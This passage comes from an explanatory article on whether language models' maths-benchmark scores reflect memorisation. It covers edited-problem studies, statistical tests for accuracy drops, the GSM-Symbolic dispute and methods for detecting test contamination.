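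Changing the numbers did not lower o1-mini's accuracy, but it revealed clear memorisation in a weaker model, MetaMath-13B. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. When the numbers changed, MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rising slightly on the test problems.

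### When only the numbers change

Other work on value-changing edits reports much larger losses, and some of these losses come from the scoring. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned problems from three competitions into templates, as GSM-Symbolic had done for grade-school problems in 2024, and generated up to five versions of each template with different numbers. Their loose score is average accuracy over the versions. Their strict score, which they recommend, gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version.

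Like pass^k, the strict score can be well below average accuracy even when changing the numbers doesn't affect how well the model does. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version solves all five only 33% of the time. The table shows both scores for AIME 2025, from a paper first published in July 2025.

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
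| Oat-Zero-7B | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-R1-7B | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

A fair comparison for the strict score would be pass^5 on the original problems. For o4-mini, this must lie between 71% (0.934^5, if all the problems are equally hard for it) and 93%. Its strict score of 76.7% is within that range, so the drop of almost 17 points could have occurred even if changing the numbers had no effect on the model. The loose score, which avoids this problem, fell by 6.4 points.

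Yao and colleagues report that 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 47.9% of their score on the American Mathematics Competitions of 2023 (AMC 2023), 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These averages use the strict score and include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a starting model with no reinforcement learning, which lost between 70% and 100%. The five models trained with reinforcement learning lost an average of 10% to 14% on the loose score.

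The paper concludes that some reinforcement learning methods fail to generalise beyond specific numbers, but the training looks better on its own loose scores. On AMC 2023, the starting model Qwen2.5-32B scored 33.4% and DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained from it, scored 92.3%. With new numbers, they scored 27.4% and 85.7%. The gain was therefore 58.9 points on the original problems and 58.3 on the altered ones. On AIME 2025, the gain was 33.8 points on the original problems and 29.4 on the altered ones.

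However, new numbers do not always produce a new answer. In one of the templates, a frog jumps along a number line, and the probability that it lands on a given number is 1/2 for every number the template can use. A model that has memorised the published answer therefore gets all five versions right. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the answer to change.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) altered the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Here too, at least eighteen models scored lower on the altered versions, ten of them by enough that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

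*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) automates the whole procedure. A language model extracts a formula from a word problem, proposes new values, and lists the phrases that have to change. Ordinary code then makes the replacements and computes the new answer. In one problem from GSM8K, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", which gives 30 + 30/5 = 36. Inserting the number 5 directly would have produced "5 clips in May", which is a different problem.

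On the altered GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by 12.2 to 25.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B). On two sets of shorter problems, most results stayed near or above 98%. The GSM8K drop is surprisingly large, given that o1-mini lost no accuracy on much harder problems. Two features of the study's design may have inflated the drop.

Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS had already answered correctly, so its score on the originals was 100% by construction, and any problem it had solved by luck could only lower its score on the altered versions. The near-perfect scores on shorter problems suggest that this effect is small. Errors in the altered problems are a bigger worry. A GSM8K problem may mention the same quantity several times, and if one mention keeps the old value, the text no longer matches the new answer. The pipeline checks for leftover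 values, but the team describes its checks as practical filters, not as proof that each new problem is sound. A tester could look at the problems on which all three models give the same "wrong" answer, since a faulty answer key would produce this pattern.

### Memory or difficulty

All 18 models scored lower on the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb*, which attributes many of the errors to remembered methods that no longer fit. In one example, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and ten of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle. The probability is therefore 10/120, or 1/12.

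In the hard variant, the three people present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Sitting three in a row is no longer enough, because the second presenter must also be in the middle. When the three sit in a row, the second presenter is in the middle one time in three, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3, or 1/36. A model that recalls the first problem still answers 1/12.

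Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the variant correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. Even on this variant, only 3 of the 10 wrong answers came from reducing the new condition to the old one.

In a second, more telling example, the original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, while the variant changes the equation and asks for only the *smallest* one, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer. Its mathematics was right, so difficulty can't explain the error. It looks a lot like the model remembered the original question, though a general habit of listing every solution would have the same effect.

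To estimate how often the models made errors because they relied on memory, the team read 20 errors from each model. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's errors to memory (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%). The sample is too small to show which model relied more on memory.

The estimate covers problems where the model solved at least one of the easier versions but failed the hard one. There were 56 of these for o1-mini. If memory caused 40% of the failures, it accounts for about 22 of them, or 8 points of accuracy, with an interval of 4 to 12 points. Across that interval, memory would explain between a quarter and three quarters of the drop. This assumes that the readers classified each error correctly, but a solution that overlooks a changed condition may reflect careless reading rather than memory.

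The greater difficulty of the hard variants is enough to explain the rest of the drop. The annotators were told to produce problems that require deeper understanding, and Huang and colleagues say that the lower scores indicate greater difficulty. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably also do worse on the hard variants.

Other results in the paper do little to separate the two causes. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard variants matched the answer to the original problem, but this undercounts misapplied methods, because using the original method on changed numbers usually gives a new wrong answer. If memory of training problems were causing the drop, it should be larger on variants of those problems, but from simple to hard variants o1-mini lost 14 points on the training part of MATH and 20 on the test part. The test part is also public, so o1-mini may have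 seen it in training, which makes this comparison less informative.

The team also showed models the original problem with its solution before asking the hard variant. After seeing these, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved, so its score stayed at 78.5%. The team takes the new failures as evidence that the original solution misled the model. But the repeated trials on the two examples show that some of those answers would have changed on any second attempt.

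### A control for difficulty

Separating the effect of memory from that of difficulty requires a third set of problems, which are as hard as the hard variants but have no familiar original. If o1-mini also scored 78% on these, difficulty would explain the whole drop. If it scored 88%, about 10 points of the drop could be attributed to the influence of the familiar problem. The best way to match the two sets would be to give both to people who don't know the originals and pair problems that similar numbers of people solve.

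New problems written to match the level of an existing test may still differ from it in difficulty. In September 2025, Google DeepMind released 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam competition. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) reports that top models, particularly Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored high on these but lower on the real 2024 Putnam problems. Memorisation would have raised scores on the 2024 problems, which were already public, so the new ones were probably easier.

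Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) partly provided such a control in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five variants of each. Four only rename the symbols, for instance to unrelated nouns or strings of random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the solution, which makes it an ambitious value-changing edit. A language model wrote these rewrites, and five further runs of it had to approve each one unanimously, twice in a row. The team checked 10% of them by hand and found no serious errors.

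The main study tested 18 models. Renaming lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while the rewrites lowered it from 78.4% to 63.5%. o3's accuracy fell from 51.5% to 38.6% on the rewrites. The team concludes that current models' main weakness is transferring a plan to a changed setting.

But a rewritten problem can be harder even when the solution follows the same steps. One problem from 1938 asks for the best proportions of a buoy with two conical ends, and the ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. In the rewrite, the buoy has one shorter cone. The steps are the same, but the last one now requires solving a cubic equation with no neat solution (the ratio is about 1.552).

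A 2026 revision of the paper addresses this objection by using another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the difficulty of each original problem and its rewrite. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not told which was which or how any model had scored. It rated the two problems equally hard in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy across the 18 models was 21.5% for the originals and 18.1% for the rewrites, a loss of 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8). The average loss over all pairs was about 10 points, which implies a loss of roughly 17 points on the pairs rated unequal.

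The original problems in the equal pairs were harder than usual, so scores on them had less room to fall. But even as a share of the original score, the loss was 16% on the equal pairs, compared with 35% overall. Difficulty therefore seems to explain at least half of the effect. The remaining loss is not much larger than the 2.0 points by which the most harmful kind of renaming lowered scores on the same problems. It could shrink further with a better judge, since Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's opinion is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

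They also gave models the opening of an expert's solution to variants the models had failed. This helped significantly with renamed problems but not with rewritten ones. If the models had merely failed to recognise the old plan, seeing how the solution starts should have helped, so this result also fits with solutions to the rewritten problems being harder to carry out.

The revision adds one newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested on a sample of 100 problems. In the 76 cases with usable answers to both versions, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. Replacing the symbols with random letters lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points. The effect evidently persists in newer models, but the revision does not report this model's results separately for pairs of equal difficulty.

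### Edits that do not make a problem harder

Another way to avoid the difficulty problem is to choose edits that leave the question as easy as before. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) takes this approach. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles in Chinese, most of them at primary-school level, and changed a key condition in each so that the solution became completely different. One puzzle asks when two cars will meet if they set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the modified version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

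The table gives average scores over five attempts at each of the 158 text problems. GPT-4o marked the answers. For the last column, the prompt also included a guarantee that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Modified | Modified, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
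| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

These drops are several times as large as those on the hard variants of MATH problems, although most of the mathematics involved is trivial. The annotators picked originals that leading models could solve, which raises the first column a little, but far too little to explain a gap of 50 or 60 points. A chain of thought did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the modified problems either.

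The models may have mistaken the changed words for typing errors. Someone who asks when two cars driving apart will meet has probably made a mistake, and a helpful reader might answer the question they meant to ask. The guarantee, included to test this explanation, raised o1's score by 11 points and DeepSeek-R1's by less than 4, so assumed typing errors explain part of the drop for o1 and little of it for R1. When the prompt also included the original puzzle with its solution, o1 reached 49.4%, still far below its score on the originals.

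Thirty-two of the modified problems have no solution, and on these o1 scored 13.8% and R1 3.1%. Models trained with a verifier have mostly seen questions that have an answer, which may make unsolvable ones harder for them. But scores were also low on the other 126 problems, where o1's works out at about 34% and R1's at about 28%.

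## Deciding whether a drop in accuracy is real

A model rarely gets the same score twice on the same test, so it may score lower on edited problems by chance alone. A tester has to rule this out before asking whether memorisation or greater difficulty caused the drop.

To decide whether a drop in accuracy is real, the tester gives the model every original problem and its edited version, several times each, with the same prompt format, sampling settings and token limit. The tester then compares each problem with its own edit, allowing for the model's tendency to get versions of the same problem right or wrong together. If the study covers many models, the tester also requires stronger evidence before concluding that any one of them got worse.

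### How far luck can move a score

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 30 problems, the number in the usual AIME 2024 test, and solves 27. Its accuracy is 90%, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30) = 0.055

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 11 points. Its upper end would be 101%, which is impossible, so statisticians prefer other formulas for scores near 0% or 100%, such as Wilson's, which gives 74% to 97% here. If the model then scores about the same on 30 unrelated problems, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 15 points.

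Extra attempts remove only part of this error. If the model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts per problem reduce the margin from 11 points to 3.4. If it always solves 27 of the problems and never solves the other 3, ten attempts give the same 90% as one, and the score is no better an estimate of accuracy on other problems of the same kind. Real models fall between these extremes.

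In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens the sampler picks. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points, so the larger figures are more likely gaps between the best and worst runs. Averaging ten runs made the scores much more stable, and the researchers recommend at least ten.

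### Comparing each problem with its own edit

Suppose a model attempts 279 problems, the number in MATH-Perturb, and an edited version of each. It solves 12 fewer of the edited problems, a drop of 4.3 percentage points. Whether this drop is convincing depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

McNemar's test uses only the problems that the model answered correctly under one version of the prompt and incorrectly under the other. If the edits had no effect, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as a change from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

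| Problems lost | Problems gained | p-value | Drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.04 | 4.3 points (0.6 to 8.0) |
| 70 | 58 | 0.3 | 4.3 points (−3.6 to 12.2) |

At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, only the 20–8 split is significant. The accuracies alone don't distinguish the two cases, so a study should also publish the numbers of problems lost and gained. Ignoring the pairing can also hide a real effect. If the model in the top row had solved 90% of the originals, a test that treated the originals and edits as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.12.

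Small tests have little chance of detecting a moderate drop. With 30 pairs and one attempt at each version, losing five problems and gaining none gives a p-value of 0.06, and losing six gives 0.03, so no drop smaller than 20 points can be significant at the 0.05 level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop, a tester needs about 310 pairs if 10% of the problems change outcome, and about 1,250 if 40% do. Finding no significant drop on a 30-problem test is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

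With several attempts at each version, the tester can subtract the model's average score on the original from its average on the edit for each problem. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of problems. With 100 problems and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 5 points. More attempts make each problem's difference less noisy, but only more problems reduce the uncertainty due to which problems were chosen for the test.

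Keeping only problems that a model has already solved, as Barker and colleagues did, can also create a drop. If the model has an 80% chance of solving each one, its score would fall from 100% to about 80% on a second attempt, even if the problems were unchanged. A tester who wants to use only problems the model can solve should choose them with one set of attempts and measure accuracy with another.

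### Holding the settings fixed

Differences in evaluation settings can change accuracy as much as chance does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8. In published evaluations of reasoning models, the number of attempts per problem ranged from 1 to 64 and the token limit from 3,000 to 32,768. A low limit is a particular problem for edited tests, because an edit that lengthens the chain of thought then causes more answers to be cut off.

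Hardware also affected scores. When the team ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Graphics processors differ in how they order and round additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, which then changes the rest of the reasoning chain. Some of the variation between clusters may have been due to chance.

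Hochlehnert and colleagues also list prompt format among the choices that affect scores. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3 8B the same 100 grade-school questions in several formats, each with eight worked examples. The model scored 55% with the standard examples, 21% when the solutions in the examples were worded differently, and 16% when they also had headings such as "Given" and "To find". With the last two formats, it often returned an empty answer. These differences are far larger than most drops that researchers attribute to edits, so it is unsafe to compare a score on an edited test with someone else's published score on the original.

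When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models under uniform conditions, several claimed gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. Many of these models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Their AIME 2024 scores fell within the range that the starting model produced across repeated runs, and the team found little or no statistically significant gain. Reinforcement learning helped more on Qwen2.5-Math, which had not been fine-tuned on R1's output. But the resulting models often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math, and scores dropped considerably on the newer AIME 2025. Supervised fine-tuning produced steadier gains across tests.

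However, the range of a model's single runs is a strict standard. An average over many runs is much more precise than one run, so two averages can differ reliably even when both lie inside that range. The conclusion also applies to small models and to reports from early 2025. Effects of this size from luck and settings could not explain a gain as large as R1-Zero's 62 points on AIME 2024.

### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

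The best-known claim that changing the numbers in a maths question lowers accuracy rests on 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned each question into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants per template, which made 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They tested 25 models on the originals and all 5,000 variants.

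Twenty-two of the models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Scores also differed between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The team suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps seen in training.

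To test for significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared a model's 50 scores on the variants with its one score on the originals. This treats the original score as exact, although it comes from a single version of the test. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the originals and averaged 80.7% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points between versions. The standard error of the average is 2.94 ÷ √50, or 0.42 points, so by this method the drop of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors. But if the original wording were nothing special, the originals would behave like a 51st version. Their score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one version in seven would be at least that far from the average in either direction.

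Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They had only the published averages, so they could not pair each original question with its variants. They treated the originals and variants as separate samples and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. They also tested for a decline across seven models together, one from each family. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

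Two of those four significant results are doubtful because the published table seems to contain copying errors. For five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, it gives both members the same score on the variants and the same standard deviation. These pairs include Gemma 7B, which had the largest drop (24.4 points), and Llama 3 8B, the model that did significantly better (by 13.6 points). When Długosz and colleagues reran these two base models, Gemma 7B lost only 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6.

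In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. They conceded that their results were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected the assumption that a model's answers resemble tosses of a biased coin. In their view, someone should solve either every version of a question or none, depending on whether they truly understand it. Gemma 2 9B solved some versions of a question but not others, even when only the names changed. They acknowledged that they should have explained their own assumptions more clearly from the start.

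This is a reasonable argument about consistency. Except for OpenAI's o1 models, the models always output the most probable next token, so differences in their answers between versions came from the text rather than random sampling. But a model can be inconsistent without being less accurate on the variants. If it fails a random fifth of all versions, including the originals, it is inconsistent even if it has memorised nothing. Evidence of leaked questions requires higher scores on the originals than on the variants, and a statistical test is needed to tell whether the difference could be luck.

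### Re-analysing 20 models

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open models again, which gave them the result for every question. They submitted their analysis for peer review in May 2026 and revised it afterwards. They used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of the variants while allowing questions to differ in difficulty:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so b measures the change from one to the other. The term u is the easiness of the template, which an original shares with its 50 variants. The model treats the values of u as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread. Without u, the analysis would treat correct answers to 50 versions of one easy question as 50 independent successes.

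The result is usually given as an odds ratio, e to the power b, which is below 1 if the variants are harder. For phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the odds ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving a question in its original form, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1, or a 48% chance of solving a variant of it.

To estimate the uncertainty in these results, the team used bootstrapping. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the regression again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Drawing whole templates keeps all versions of a question together. The table gives results for six of the 20 models.

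| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio, with 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.39) | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.79) | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 (0.22 to 0.91) | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.0 | 69.9 | 0.48 (0.21 to 1.07) | 0.078 | 0.864 |
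| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 90.0 | 87.6 | 0.58 (0.14 to 1.81) | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.0 | 47.7 | 0.98 (0.53 to 1.71) | 0.954 | 1.000 |

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants when each was tested separately. But even if none of the 20 models had really got worse, we would expect one to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The last column corrects for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. This raises Phi-3.5-mini's p-value from 0.013 to 0.25. Only phi-2's drop remains significant after the correction.

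In the re-run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that a model did equally well on both sets. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost slightly more than Gemma 2B, but the two fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The interval for Gemma 2 27B Instruct is so wide that the variants could have cut its odds of success to a seventh or nearly doubled them. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 original questions, each of which the models answered once. Adding more original questions would narrow them, but generating another 5,000 variants from the same templates would hardly help.

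All 19 models changed in the same direction, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks because they answered the same questions and many belong to the same families. Anything that makes this set of variants harder than the originals would lower all their scores.

### The effect of larger numbers

One such difference is the size of the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the overall range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger ones. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. One variant requires the same method but harder arithmetic, with 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 stacking rings and 238 toys in all.

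The ICLR Blogposts analysis had already pointed out that this template could not reproduce the question it was based on, because the template required a total above 100. From tests of simple addition, it estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with numbers from the template's range. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's published drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from only one template.

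Długosz and colleagues included the size of the numbers in their regression. They measured it by summing the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits in each question. The total is 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.4 for the variant. For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit multiplied the odds of success by 0.74, so the larger numbers alone would roughly halve its odds on the variant.

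Długosz and colleagues fitted this second regression to the eight models with significant drops. Larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy in four of them. The effect of the variants was no longer significant in four models once number size was taken into account, and three of these were among the four affected by larger numbers. The researchers conclude that larger numbers account for half of the significant cases, but the estimates support this better for some models than for others. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved a long way towards 1, from 0.33 to 0.59. Gemma 2B's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so number size explained little of its drop, even though its p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081 and crossed the significance threshold.

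Another experiment gives better evidence that arithmetic was phi-2's problem. When phi-2 had to do the calculations itself, it scored 20 points lower on the variants than on the originals. When it was asked instead to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants.

Stronger models make fewer arithmetic errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in the answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This difference would lower accuracy on a four-step problem by about 2 points if every error made the final answer wrong. For the base version of the same model, the regression showed no effect of number size, and the drop of 7.9 points remained. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the base model relied on patterns learned from training data, but they had no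 direct evidence.

The re-analysis left out all four OpenAI models in the original study, including the only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. In the published results, o1-mini scored 93.0% on the original questions and 94.5% on the variants, while o1-preview scored 96.0% and 92.7%. With only 100 original questions, o1-preview's 3.3-point drop could easily be due to chance. Neither side of the dispute therefore has good evidence that changing the numbers lowers reasoning models' accuracy.

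Długosz and colleagues also excluded the problems with irrelevant clauses (GSM-NoOp), on which the ICLR Blogposts analysis had found a significant drop in accuracy for every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with newly written clauses. It found no significant drop after excluding clauses that might reasonably affect the answer.

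### Average accuracy and consistency

A model can have a high average score and still be too unreliable for some uses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images, grouped into 136 families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly (pass@1). On a stricter measure called family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

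Family pass^4 requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the prompts in a family. The meaning of the reported 85.8% average depends on how many answers have to be right. If it were four, one for each prompt, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass 0.97^4, or 88.5%, of the families. The reported average would then look much like the result of occasional random errors.

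However, the published scores are too low for that reading. A pass@1 of 96% could be as low as 95.5% before rounding, so at most 4.5% of answers are wrong. Even if every error fell in a different family, a model would fail at most 4 × 4.5%, or 18%, of the families and score at least 82%. The lowest score among the top five was 80.5%, so the measure must count more than four answers per family. Four attempts at each of the four prompts would make 16.

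If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families (0.97^16). The five models did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a small share of the families. At 97% accuracy, a model gives an average of 0.48 wrong answers per family. All of these fall in the 14.2% of families that the models failed, so each failed family has an average of about 3.4 wrong answers out of 16, compared with about 1.2 if errors were independent. The errors apparently reflect persistent trouble with particular prompts, not just random slips.

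Part of the gap between 97% and 85.8% therefore comes from requiring 16 correct answers instead of one, as with the strict score in VAR-MATH. A tester could measure how much the differences between prompts add to the gap by comparing 16 attempts spread across a family of related prompts with 16 attempts at a single prompt from that family.

The scores don't estimate how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the families from prompts that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts, which excluded tasks that all five handled reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who works only with text would probably see fewer failures.

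## Checking whether the test was in the training data

A model may do worse on edited problems because it remembers the originals, but the drop alone does not show that it saw them. Testers can check for contamination more directly in four ways, depending on what the developer makes available. They can search the training data if they have access to it, or run likelihood tests if they can see the probability the model gives to each token. They can also ask the model to restore a hidden part of the test, which requires only its answers, or compare its scores on old and new problems, which requires only scores and dates.

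### Searching the training text

To search for a test item, a tester removes punctuation and capitals, cuts the item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and counts how many runs occur in the training documents. Take the question "One pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and a second pipe fills it in 6. How long do they take together?" It has 22 words, which make 15 runs. An exact copy on a website matches all 15, but a copy with "hrs" for "hours" and "six" for "6" matches none, because every run contains either "hours" or "6".

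A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that the model learned the answer, since the document may contain the question without a solution. A search that finds nothing can't rule out a paraphrase or a translation. It also can't rule out exposure in other stages of training, such as SFT on solutions written by a model that had seen the test.

Few developers publish their training data, so Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, as they did for 13.8% of the questions. But a page may have gone online after the models were trained, and the training data may include pages that a search engine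 doesn't return. They also estimate that leaks added 5.4 points to accuracy on science and technology questions, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4. They didn't compare how models did on flagged and unflagged questions.

### Training on a known number of copies

Even with full access to the training data, it is hard to tell how much a leaked question helped a model, because questions that appear on many websites may also be easier. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Hubble* by inserting text at random. They trained pairs of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models in each pair were trained the same way, except that one model's data also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. The questions came from MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and four other tests, two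 of them newer than the rest of the training data.

The team randomly assigned test items to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller tests. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted text. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

Random assignment allows two comparisons. Comparing one model's accuracy on items with one copy in the training data and items with none measures the effect of a single exposure. Comparing the accuracy of the two models in a pair on items with no copies shows whether seeing part of a test helps with the rest.

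Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once is memorised better in a small training set than in a large one. They also inserted text at different phases of training in six further models, which could forget text that appeared only early on. A single match in a very large training set is therefore weaker evidence of an inflated score than a single match in a small one, especially if it appeared early in training. Commercial models differ from these, though. Llama 3 was already trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger set, and reasoning models go through further training that may include the test again.

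### Likelihood tests

A model usually gives a higher probability to a text it was trained on than to a similar text it was not trained on. Testers measure this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln(p) for a token the model gives probability p. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs are 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 2.30, and the average is 0.68. A lower average means the model gave the text a higher probability per token overall.

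Ordinary phrases also have a low NLL, so the tester needs comparable items that the model has certainly not seen. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random seen item gets a higher detection score than a random unseen one. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. If the seen items are older than the unseen ones, a detector may detect only the difference in age, so Wei and colleagues offer their randomly inserted texts as a testbed.

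A positive result shows that the test items are more familiar to the model than the comparison items. The test items may have been in the training data even if the result is negative, because they may have been paraphrased there, or later training may have hidden the traces.

### How reinforcement learning hides the traces

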